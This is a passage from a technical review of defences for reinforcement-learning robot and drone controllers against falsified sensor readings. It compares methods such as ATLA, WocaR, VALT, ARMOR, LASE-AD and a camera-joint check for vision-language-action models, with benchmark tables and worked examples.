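| ATLA | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
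| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Memory alone made little difference, but adding it to ATLA improved results on all four robots. This suggests that an agent learns to use its history against false readings only if it encounters them in training. ATLA without memory was less robust than the smoothness penalty on every robot, although the paper's text claims the reverse for Hopper and Walker2d.

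The combination of all three was the most robust on every robot. Without an attack, it lowered the return by 6% on Ant and 14% on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and slightly raised it on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it outperformed the smoothness penalty alone both with and without an attack, so robustness did not require the large loss in return that the penalty alone caused.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

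ATLA roughly doubles the amount of training because it trains both the policy and the adversary. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaces the adversary with a calculation. Its method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), first uses convex relaxation to bound the set of actions that an attacker could provoke in each state.

A second critic then estimates the return if the attacker always provokes the worst action in the set:

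Q_worst(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × min over provokable a′ of Q_worst(s′, a′)]

The formula resembles the one for an optimal policy, but with a minimum in place of the maximum. The critic learns from experience the agent has already gathered, so it requires no extra practice. Convex relaxation may include some actions that no attacker could provoke, which makes the formula's exact solution pessimistic.

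The policy's objective is its ordinary return plus its worst-case return multiplied by a weight k. Suppose crossing the narrow bridge gives a return of 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, while crossing the wide bridge gives 90 and 80. The narrow bridge then scores 100 + 20k and the wide one 90 + 80k, so the agent should choose the wide bridge when k is greater than 1/6.

WocaR also adds a smoothness penalty, but weights each state by how much better the best action is than the worst. In Pong, this makes the penalty large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle, and small when the ball is so far away that the next move hardly matters. Removing this weighting made the HalfCheetah agent less robust.

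In Liang and colleagues' tests, WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. On Atari, they compared WocaR with the smoothness penalty using PA-AD, an attack that first learns which wrong action to provoke and then calculates an image to provoke it. When PA-AD could change each pixel by up to three brightness steps, it reduced the score in BankHeist from 1,245 to 489 for the agent with the smoothness penalty, and from 1,220 to 754 for the WocaR agent. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, the two agents looked almost equally robust, with scores of 1,176 and 1,214. WocaR also took about 18 hours to train, compared with 35 for the smoothness penalty.

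### Reusing the agent's own value estimates

Nakanishi and colleagues further reduced the amount of practice. PPO learns only from recent experience, whereas SAC stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs far fewer steps. A learned adversary works poorly with this approach because the adversary's experience goes out of date whenever the agent changes.

Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), derives the adversary from SAC's existing critic, which estimates Q(s, a), the return from action a in the true state s. To measure the harm from a false observation ŝ, the method computes the actions the policy would take given ŝ, then averages the critic's estimates for those actions in the true state. The result, V(s, ŝ), is the agent's expected return, and reversing its sign gives the adversary's. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds for a fixed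 policy, so the adversary needs no critic or training of its own.

The adversary doesn't always choose the most harmful observation. In one version it chooses each permitted ŝ with a probability proportional to

exp(−V(s, ŝ)/τ)

where τ controls how selective it is. Suppose three false observations would leave the agent with returns of 100, 90 and 50. With τ = 20, the adversary chooses the worst one 82% of the time. With τ = 100, it chooses it only 44% of the time. A second version mixes the single worst observation found by a gradient search with uniformly random ones.

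Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with earlier methods under eight attacks, including adversaries trained with SAC as well as PPO. Each cell in the table shows a median-performing agent's return without an attack and its lowest return under any attack. Some of the ATLA and VALT agents also used a smoothness penalty.

| Training | Steps (millions) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
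| PPO | 5–10 | 5,917 → −128 | 3,018 → 871 | 3,895 → 540 | 5,628 → −404 |
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5–10 | 5,613 → 2,839 | 3,617 → 1,528 | 4,323 → 281 | 5,543 → 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10–20 | 5,082 → 3,504 | 3,484 → 1,806 | 3,948 → 2,359 | 5,433 → 2,408 |
| WocaR | 2–10 | 4,388 → 1,566 | 3,689 → 1,575 | 4,579 → 3,791 | 5,501 → −637 |
| SAC | 0.5–3 | 10,985 → −51 | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 6,583 → −1,953 |
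| SAC, smoothness penalty | 0.5–3 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 6,790 → 68 |
| VALT, selective adversary | 0.5–3 | 5,881 → 3,584 | 3,228 → 2,986 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 6,719 → 2,757 |
| VALT, worst or random | 0.5–3 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 6,332 → 1,487 |

No method was the most robust on every robot. VALT did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the smoothness penalty from 2020 did best on Walker2d when combined with SAC and on Ant when combined with PPO. The penalty failed badly in the reverse pairings, leaving SAC with a return of 68 on Ant and PPO with 281 on Walker2d. A designer therefore can't assume that a method's success on one robot, or with one learning algorithm, will carry over to another.

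WocaR did worse on Ant here than its original tests suggested, partly because it faced a stronger attacker. Its lowest return was −637, against a PA-AD attacker trained with SAC, compared with 896 when that attacker was trained with PPO.

SAC was the more capable of the two undefended algorithms, earning a higher return than PPO on all four robots without an attack. On Hopper it was also far more robust, with a retained share of 0.93 compared with 0.29 for PPO, although neither algorithm was trained against attacks. On Ant and Walker2d, however, SAC had a lower return than PPO under attack. On HalfCheetah, SAC earned nearly twice as much as PPO without an attack, but both failed completely under attack.

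The effect of robust training on performance without an attack varied just as widely. On HalfCheetah, the more robust version of VALT earned 45% less reward than ordinary SAC, but on Walker2d and Ant, at least one version matched or exceeded ordinary SAC.

### Adjusting the strength of the attack

VALT also showed that an attack used in training can be too strong. When every training observation was adversarial, the Ant agent facing the selective adversary became so pessimistic that training broke down. An even mix of true and false observations generally worked well.

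Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength at every step instead. Their attacker must leave a chosen fraction of the possible return within the agent's reach:

lowest permitted return = worst-case return + fraction × (ordinary return − worst-case return)

On the narrow bridge in the earlier example, the ordinary return is 100 and the worst case is 20, so a fraction of 0.6 sets the floor at 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The floor on the wide bridge is 86, so if the attacker pushes the agent down to the floor on both bridges, the agent still gets a higher return on the wide one. With a fraction of 0.9, the floors are 92 on the narrow bridge and 89 on the wide one, and the agent goes back to the narrow bridge. The fraction therefore controls how much ordinary performance the agent will give up for safety.

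The true floor depends on the best possible response to each attack, which is unknown in realistic tasks. Schott and colleagues approximate it with a slowly updated copy of the agent and a network that predicts the return for each attack strength. At each step, the attacker tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one that keeps the predicted return from falling below the floor. It then draws a random strength, usually below this limit, so the network also learns about other strengths.

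The method was tested on HalfCheetah by training an already trained SAC agent for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at a single attack strength withstood that strength but did much worse at others, including noticeably weaker ones. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. Training against the adaptive attacker with a fraction of 0.6 gave higher returns than either alternative, both at every test strength and without an attack.

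These results are preliminary because they come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The main tests also used the same type of attack as the training, although Schott and colleagues report similar patterns with other types. Training took 30 million steps, thirty times as many as VALT needed on a version of the same robot. The method is meant to determine how strong a training attack should be, not to reduce the computation that training requires.

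### Safety limits and margins

A controller with a safety limit should be judged by how many times it violates that limit under attack. Fan and colleagues tested their attack on six hardened versions of the safe controllers. Smoothness regularization reduced the safety violations caused by the attack, but adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. They also tried five ways of contaminating the recorded demonstrations so that an attacker who learned from them would build a weaker attack, but this protection was inconsistent too.

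A controller can also be safer because it stays further from its limit. This may be why the slower controllers for the car in the corridor had far fewer unsafe steps than the original at the largest attack budget.

Designers can build in a safety margin by training a policy with a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose a car must not exceed 10 km/h and its controller aims for the highest permitted speed. If an attacker makes the speed sensor read 1.5 km/h too low, a controller trained with a limit of 10 km/h will drive at 11.5 km/h, while one trained with a limit of 8 km/h will drive at 9.5 km/h, which is still safe. However, the stricter limit makes the car slower even when there is no attack, and the margin fails once the sensor reads more than 2 km/h too low.

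A smoother controller needs a smaller margin. If the same false reading changed the car's speed by only 0.5 km/h, a training limit of 9.5 km/h would be enough. But a controller that responds less to its speed sensor also corrects real changes in speed more slowly, for example on a hill. The designer has to weigh these slower corrections against the lower driving speed that a larger margin requires.

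### Protection against one disturbance and exposure to another

All these methods train agents against a particular set of false observations, so an agent may learn a defense that works only within that set. Liang and colleagues cite Ezgi Korkmaz's warning that adversarially trained agents may still be sensitive to new kinds of perturbation. They also report that a Walker2d agent trained with PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA that uses the PA-AD attacker, learned to hop on one leg. Hopping earned a high return under attack, but the agent may have overfit to that attacker. The WocaR agent instead learned to lower its body, which would make a walking robot more stable against many disturbances.

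The drone policies are stronger evidence. They trained on computed errors but failed under a fixed GPS offset, although they may have been poor at the task to begin with.

Vision-language-action models show the same problem. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on images containing adversarial patches restored most of its success when patches were present. However, models hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to other kinds of disturbance. Training on camera attacks also helped OpenVLA much less against light projection than against blur caused by ultrasound.

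The budgets in the robot experiments, which range from 0.05 to 0.15 in normalized units, are also small compared with the position errors that spoofing can cause. If normalization divides each reading by its standard deviation, and a drone's position had a standard deviation of 50 meters during training, the largest budget would allow an error of 7.5 meters. A learned adversary could hold that error in one direction for a whole flight, so ATLA can in principle prepare a policy for a small, steady offset, but it would not do so for a drift of 20 or 40 meters.

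Raising the budget for every reading would not solve this, because it would either train the drone to ignore its position or leave it with little information to act on. An adversary would match GPS spoofing more closely if it could slowly move the reported position a long way but could not alter the camera or inertial readings. The policy could then increase its return by learning when to trust the other sensors. In the robot experiments in this section, the attackers could instead change every reading at once, so the agents had no reliable sensor to fall back on.

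## Detecting false readings and controlling without them

A designer can assume that some part of the system stays reliable, such as one sensor or a model of the machine's motion, and use it to detect or replace a false reading, rather than preparing the policy for attacks on every reading. This suits spoofing, which typically alters one channel, but it protects the system only while the assumption holds.

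### A state representation learned from labeled attacks

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts a second network, called an encoder, between a drone's sensors and its policy. The encoder condenses the readings into a list of 20 numbers, and the policy receives only this list.

Training has two stages. In the first, a simulator attacks the drone's sensors. A "teacher" encoder receives the drone's position, speed, orientation and rotation rate, and a description of the attack, such as a 5-meter error in GPS position along one axis for 10 seconds. PPO then trains the policy on the teacher's output. Knowing the attack makes the task much easier, because the teacher can in principle subtract the error.

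A real drone gets no such description. In the second stage, a "student" encoder receives only the last 200 sets of state values derived from the sensors, and learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Its training minimizes

‖student's list − teacher's list‖² + ‖action from student's list − action from teacher's list‖² + error in naming the attack

The policy stays unchanged and flies with the student encoder.

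The student can match the teacher only if the history contains evidence of the false reading. Suppose two flights produce the same 200 sets of values, but the position is accurate in one and 10 meters off in the other. The teacher is given this difference and produces a different list for each flight. If both flights are equally common, minimizing squared error trains the student to output the average of the two lists, which may suit neither flight. The encoders also output a measure of uncertainty, which could let the policy fly more cautiously in such cases.

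Dash and colleagues attacked five sensors of a simulated quadcopter. The GPS error drifted by 1 to 20 meters for up to a minute. The errors in the other sensors oscillated or varied randomly. A mission counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 meters of its goal. The comparison included robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy alongside an adversary, and a hybrid recovery policy (HRP), which combines a learned policy with a conventional stabilizing controller. The table shows success rates, with crash rates in brackets.

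| Attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40% (50%) | 82% (0%) | 87% (0%) |
| Gyroscope | 32% (60%) | 78% (0%) | 83% (0%) |
| Accelerometer | 30% (50%) | 80% (0%) | 83% (0%) |
| Magnetometer | 62% (15%) | 92% (0%) | 94% (0%) |
| Optical flow | 46% (30%) | 83% (0%) | 90% (0%) |
| GPS, slowly growing error | 58.5% (22%) | 63.2% (18.4%) | 80.7% (0%) |

ARMOR led RARL by 2 to 7 points in the first five tests, but by 17 points when the GPS error grew slowly, the test most like real spoofing. In that test, ARMOR strayed 3.2 meters from its ideal position on average, compared with 0.1 meters under the ordinary GPS attack. The success measure doesn't reflect this difference because it allows errors of up to 5 meters.

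Dash and colleagues also trained policies on attacks against a single sensor and tested them on others.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | RARL success | ARMOR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 50% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 55% |

ARMOR's success rates were 17 to 33 points below its single-sensor results in the first table, whereas RARL's fell almost to zero. ARMOR transferred better than most of the hardened drone and vision-language-action policies, although this result comes from one simulator and one type of drone. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on several sensors at once remain a weakness.

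ARMOR's robustness did not noticeably reduce its performance without attacks. After 500,000 training steps without attacks, it reached a reward of about 2,200, as did an ordinary policy with no encoder. Dash and colleagues don't report success rates without attacks, so we can't calculate the share of success retained under attack.

By the same comparison, ARMOR's robustness came from separate engineering rather than learned capability. The two policies were about equally capable, but under GPS spoofing the ordinary policy crashed in every mission. ARMOR did learn to withstand the attack, but only because its designers simulated attacks, labeled them and trained an encoder to use the labels.

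Two details complicate that verdict. ARMOR withstood many attacks that were not in its training, so the encoder must have learned something more general than a list of known attacks. The ordinary policy also lacked the 200-step history, so the comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of attack data. A better test would give an encoder the same history but train it only on flights without attacks. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' walking robots, for which memory helped little until training included attacks.

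ARMOR also assumes that the motors receive the commands the policy chose. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested ARMOR against an attacker who alters those commands. Even after training on such attacks, ARMOR completed about 50% of missions with one of four commands corrupted, compared with about 40% for an ordinary policy. With all four corrupted, ARMOR completed none. ASGARD adds a small network between the policy and the motors, which corrects each command using an encoded history of the flight. ASGARD completed 95% of missions with one corrupted command and 67% with four. But it assumes that the sensor readings have not been falsified, and neither study tested an attacker who could falsify both readings and commands.

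### Identifying the false sensor

ARMOR never switches a sensor off. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) introduces LASE-AD, a method that tries to identify which sensor is giving false readings and then control the machine without it.

LASE-AD starts with alerts from an existing anomaly detector, which compares each part of the state estimate with the prediction of an extended Kalman filter. An alert may indicate that the position estimate is wrong, but several sensors can contribute to that estimate, so LASE-AD uses a map of which sensors affect which parts of the state estimate.

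Andersson and Dán tested it on a version of CartPole with three sensors. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle, and an inertial sensor measures the cart's acceleration and the pole's rotation rate. The position estimate combines the wheel encoder and the camera, while the speed estimate combines the wheel encoder and the inertial sensor. If alerts appear for both estimates, false readings from the wheel encoder alone could explain them. If the wheel encoder is correct, the camera and the inertial sensor must both be giving false readings. If each sensor has a 1% chance of being under attack, an attack on the wheel encoder alone starts out about a hundred times as likely as an attack on the other two.

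For each sensor, LASE-AD keeps a belief b, the probability that the sensor is under attack, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new b = b × P(alerts | attack) / [b × P(alerts | attack) + (1 − b) × P(alerts | no attack)]

Suppose b is 10%, and the detector raises an alert 70% of the time under attack and 5% of the time without one. One alert raises b to 61%, and a second independent alert raises it to 96%. Real alerts tend to come in runs, so LASE-AD also accounts for whether the previous step had an alert.

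When the alerts are inconclusive, LASE-AD can probe the system. It calculates one state estimate with the suspect sensor and another without it, then chooses the motor command for which the two estimates predict the most different next readings. The command must keep the machine safe under both estimates. The next readings then favor one estimate over the other. Probing works only if a command's effect depends on the machine's state, because otherwise the command would shift both predictions equally and wouldn't help distinguish the estimates.

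Probing disturbs the task, so its benefit has to outweigh the disturbance. Suppose the alerts detect 70% of attacks with 20% false alarms, while a probe detects 90% with 5% false alarms. If b, the probability of an attack, is 50%, probing lowers the chance of misjudging the sensor from 25% to 7.5%. If b is 2%, the chance is 2% either way, because even a positive result would leave an attack less likely than not. In a simplified model, Andersson and Dán prove that the immediate benefit of probing can outweigh the disturbance only within a single middle range of beliefs, and that an optimal policy always probes in that range.

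Once LASE-AD flags a sensor as unreliable, it disables the sensor and recalculates its recent estimates from stored readings. This removes errors already in the estimate.

Each attack in the tests added a fixed error to the readings, and each scenario was simulated 50 times for 10 seconds. Three of the comparison methods were Kalman filters that give less weight to suspicious readings. A fourth ignored all the sensors after an alarm and relied on the filter's predictions. Andersson and Dán gave these methods an advantage by tuning the three filters separately for each attack and supplying the fourth with the time the attack ended. Some of these methods never failed when the attack on the wheel encoder lasted half a second, but in the longer attacks, including both multi-sensor scenarios, the pole fell in every run that used them. LASE-AD failed far less often in the longer attacks, and it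 did not worsen control when there was no attack.

The comparison methods failed because prediction errors build up when a filter has no readings to correct them. LASE-AD kept using the sensors it still treated as reliable. A version without probing also outperformed the comparison methods, but probing improved the results further, especially in the multi-sensor scenarios. In one of these, the attack on the wheel encoder ended a second before the attack on the inertial sensor. The version without probing continued to treat the wheel encoder as unreliable during that second, while the version with probing stopped doing so sooner.

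Two of the three sensors gave false readings for part of that scenario, and no estimator can withstand every possible attack on that many. LASE-AD probably coped because the errors began suddenly and did not agree with one another. A drift slow enough to raise no alerts would give it almost no evidence of an attack. LASE-AD also needs an accurate model of the machine, a known false-alarm rate and motor commands that have not been tampered with. It treats attacks on different sensors as independent, although one attacker might coordinate them.

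### Monitoring the policy's value estimates

The critic that helped train a policy can also detect attacks. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, monitored the critic's estimates of future return during simulated drone flights. In normal flights, these estimates gradually approached zero as the drone neared its goal. After spoofing began, they dropped and stayed low.

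The detector uses Bayesian online change-point detection. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible "run length", the number of steps since the typical level of the estimates last changed. For each run length, it predicts the next estimate from the average over that run. A long run remains probable while new estimates stay close to its average. If several fall far below that average, a short run becomes more probable, and the detector raises an alarm once the most probable run length is below a threshold.

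This method can't respond to a change immediately. Panda and Guo assume a constant chance of change at every step, and under their update rule the probability that a change happened at the current step equals that constant whatever the new estimate is, so evidence of a change has to come from later steps. They don't report how many steps an alarm takes, although a drone can fly well off course during a long delay.

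Over 20 test episodes, the detector's accuracy was close to perfect. It missed fewer attacks than thresholds on the satellite signal or the Page-Hinkley test, another statistical test for changes, and it raised fewer false alarms than an LSTM network trained to recognize normal sequences. With only 20 episodes, however, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14% even if the detector had caught the attack in every one.

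The attack was also unusually easy to detect from the critic's estimates. Over 50 steps, the reported position moved from the true position to a fixed point, then stayed there wherever the drone flew. The mission appeared to be failing, so the estimated return fell. The detector responds to flights that appear to be going badly, which is only indirect evidence of spoofing. In the earlier example of a drone with a drifting position, the reported flight looks normal, so the critic's estimates might stay normal too. An unexpected obstacle could lower the estimates even when every sensor is accurate.

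### Recovering a position after an alarm

Panda and Guo did not test any response to an alarm and left switching to other sensors for future work. Responding can be harder than detection. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated eight drones running ArduPilot and applied the same GPS error to all of them. The error grew by 20 centimeters a second and shifted their reported positions by about 10 meters, but the autopilots' built-in checks raised no alarm. In related simulations, a separate monitor that analyzed the filters' prediction errors detected every attack, with one false alarm in ten runs without an attack, but it could not determine where the drones were.

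The drones could measure the distances between them by radio, but this did not expose the shared error, because the distances stay the same when every reported position shifts by the same amount. Park and Yoo therefore gave half the drones an "anchor", a position estimate from a source other than satellites, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks. Because the distances determine the formation's shape and the anchors determine its location, the method could locate the other drones to within 0.39 meters.

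Recovery depends on an honest majority of anchors. In tests with false anchors, the error was 0.31 meters when a quarter of them were false and 2.27 meters when half were. Even an honest anchor has to be accurate. If its own estimate can drift by γ centimeters a second, the slowest spoofed drift that Park and Yoo's detector could reliably catch was about

2.66γ + 1.3 centimeters a second

With γ = 1, a spoofed drift of just under 4 centimeters a second could go undetected, which adds up to about 2.4 meters in a minute.

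### Checking the camera against the joints

Wang, Xu and Li try to protect vision-language-action models by checking the camera image against the arm's joint sensors, which measure how far each joint has turned.

Their defense first calculates where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image, using the joint readings, the robot's dimensions and the camera's calibrated position. It then estimates where the model "sees" the robot. To do this, it compares the image encoder's output for each small region with typical outputs for the robot and for the background, collected from ordinary demonstrations. Regions that resemble the robot get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The mismatch score is

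√(sum over regions of weight × squared distance to the nearest expected robot region)

If 90% of the weight lies where the robot should be and 10% lies on a patch 8 regions away, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5. With all the weight in the right place, it is zero.

If the score exceeds a threshold, the defense identifies the regions outside the expected robot area that contribute most to the mismatch. It prevents the image encoder from using them, one at a time, until the score falls below the threshold or the defense reaches a limit. This requires neither retraining the VLA model nor examples of attacks.

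The table shows success rates without and with the defense, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Attack | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% → 68% | 92% → 92% |
| EDPA | 0% → 62% | 82% → 92% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% → 63% | 76% → 92% |
| Picture of a second robot arm | 4% → 60% | 45% → 83% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% → 62% | 21% → 89% |

The defense restored most of the lost success without lowering performance on unaltered images. It flagged about 98% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 94% for π0, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. A false alarm does little harm here because it hides part of one image instead of stopping the robot.

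An independent sensor helps detect the attack that uses a picture of a second arm. On this attack with OpenVLA, five detectors that used only the camera image scored between 0.50 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, while the check against the joint sensors scored 0.97. The picture looks natural, so the image alone contains little evidence of an attack.

The defense also worked on a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defense.

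Wang, Xu and Li then tested attackers who knew about the defense. One designed a patch that left the model's features for the robot intact, and another directly minimized the mismatch score. In both cases, patches that avoided the mismatch did little more damage than random noise, while those that remained effective were easy to detect. This is encouraging, but they adapted only one type of patch and tested it on OpenVLA in a single LIBERO suite. A different search might find a patch that is both effective and hard to detect, just as Robust Sarsa found an effective attack on the Walker2d agent, which had seemed robust to weaker attacks.

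The defense checks only where the robot appears to be, so a patch that changed how the model perceives the cup, but not the arm, could produce no mismatch. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this gap, but expect such patches to transfer less well between tasks. The camera also has to stay where it was during calibration. A shift of 5 degrees produced a mismatch that the detector could usually distinguish from normal operation. This helps operators find a displaced camera, but they could mistake the mismatch for an attack.

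### What each design has to trust

The table compares the assumptions behind the five defenses against false readings.

| Design | What has to stay honest | What has to be accurate | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Enough sensors to reveal the false one, and the motor commands | The attacks simulated in training | False readings that agree with one another, or altered commands |
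| LASE-AD | Enough sensors to estimate the state, and the motor commands | The dynamics model and the anomaly detector | An error that raises no alerts |
| Value-based detection | The drone's other inputs, such as obstacle positions | The normal range of value estimates | A false position that makes the flight look normal |
| Anchored positions | Most anchors and the distance measurements | The anchors' own estimates | A false majority, or a very slow drift |
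| Camera and joint check | The joint sensors | The robot's dimensions and the camera calibration | A patch that affects only how the model perceives other objects |

The assumption that a sensor can be trusted is the easiest of these to check. Someone who places a printed patch in front of a camera cannot affect the joint sensors, so they remain a reliable reference however well the patch works. A spoofer cannot alter a dynamics model either, but the model can replace the sensors only briefly, as the CartPole tests showed.

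A detector is hard to trust because it processes the same readings that the attacker can falsify. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim found that an adaptive sensor bias could defeat the state estimators of PX4 and ArduPilot, and often a separate anomaly detector. Placing a module outside the policy is therefore not enough to make it secure, because it also needs information that the attacker cannot falsify.

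Drones have less of this information than robot arms. An arm's base stays in a known place, so its joint angles determine where the gripper is. A drone's inertial sensors cannot determine its position this way, so correcting a long GPS drift takes another outside reference, such as landmarks or radio beacons, which an attacker might also tamper with. The joint check's success is therefore weak evidence about GPS spoofing. The most relevant results for drones are ARMOR's 80.7% success rate under a slowly growing GPS error and the positions that Park and Yoo recovered with anchors, both from simulation. Dash and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew how ARMOR works. Park and Yoo did test one against their own detector, and that attacker changed the timing of the drift and delayed detection by a factor of 5.7.
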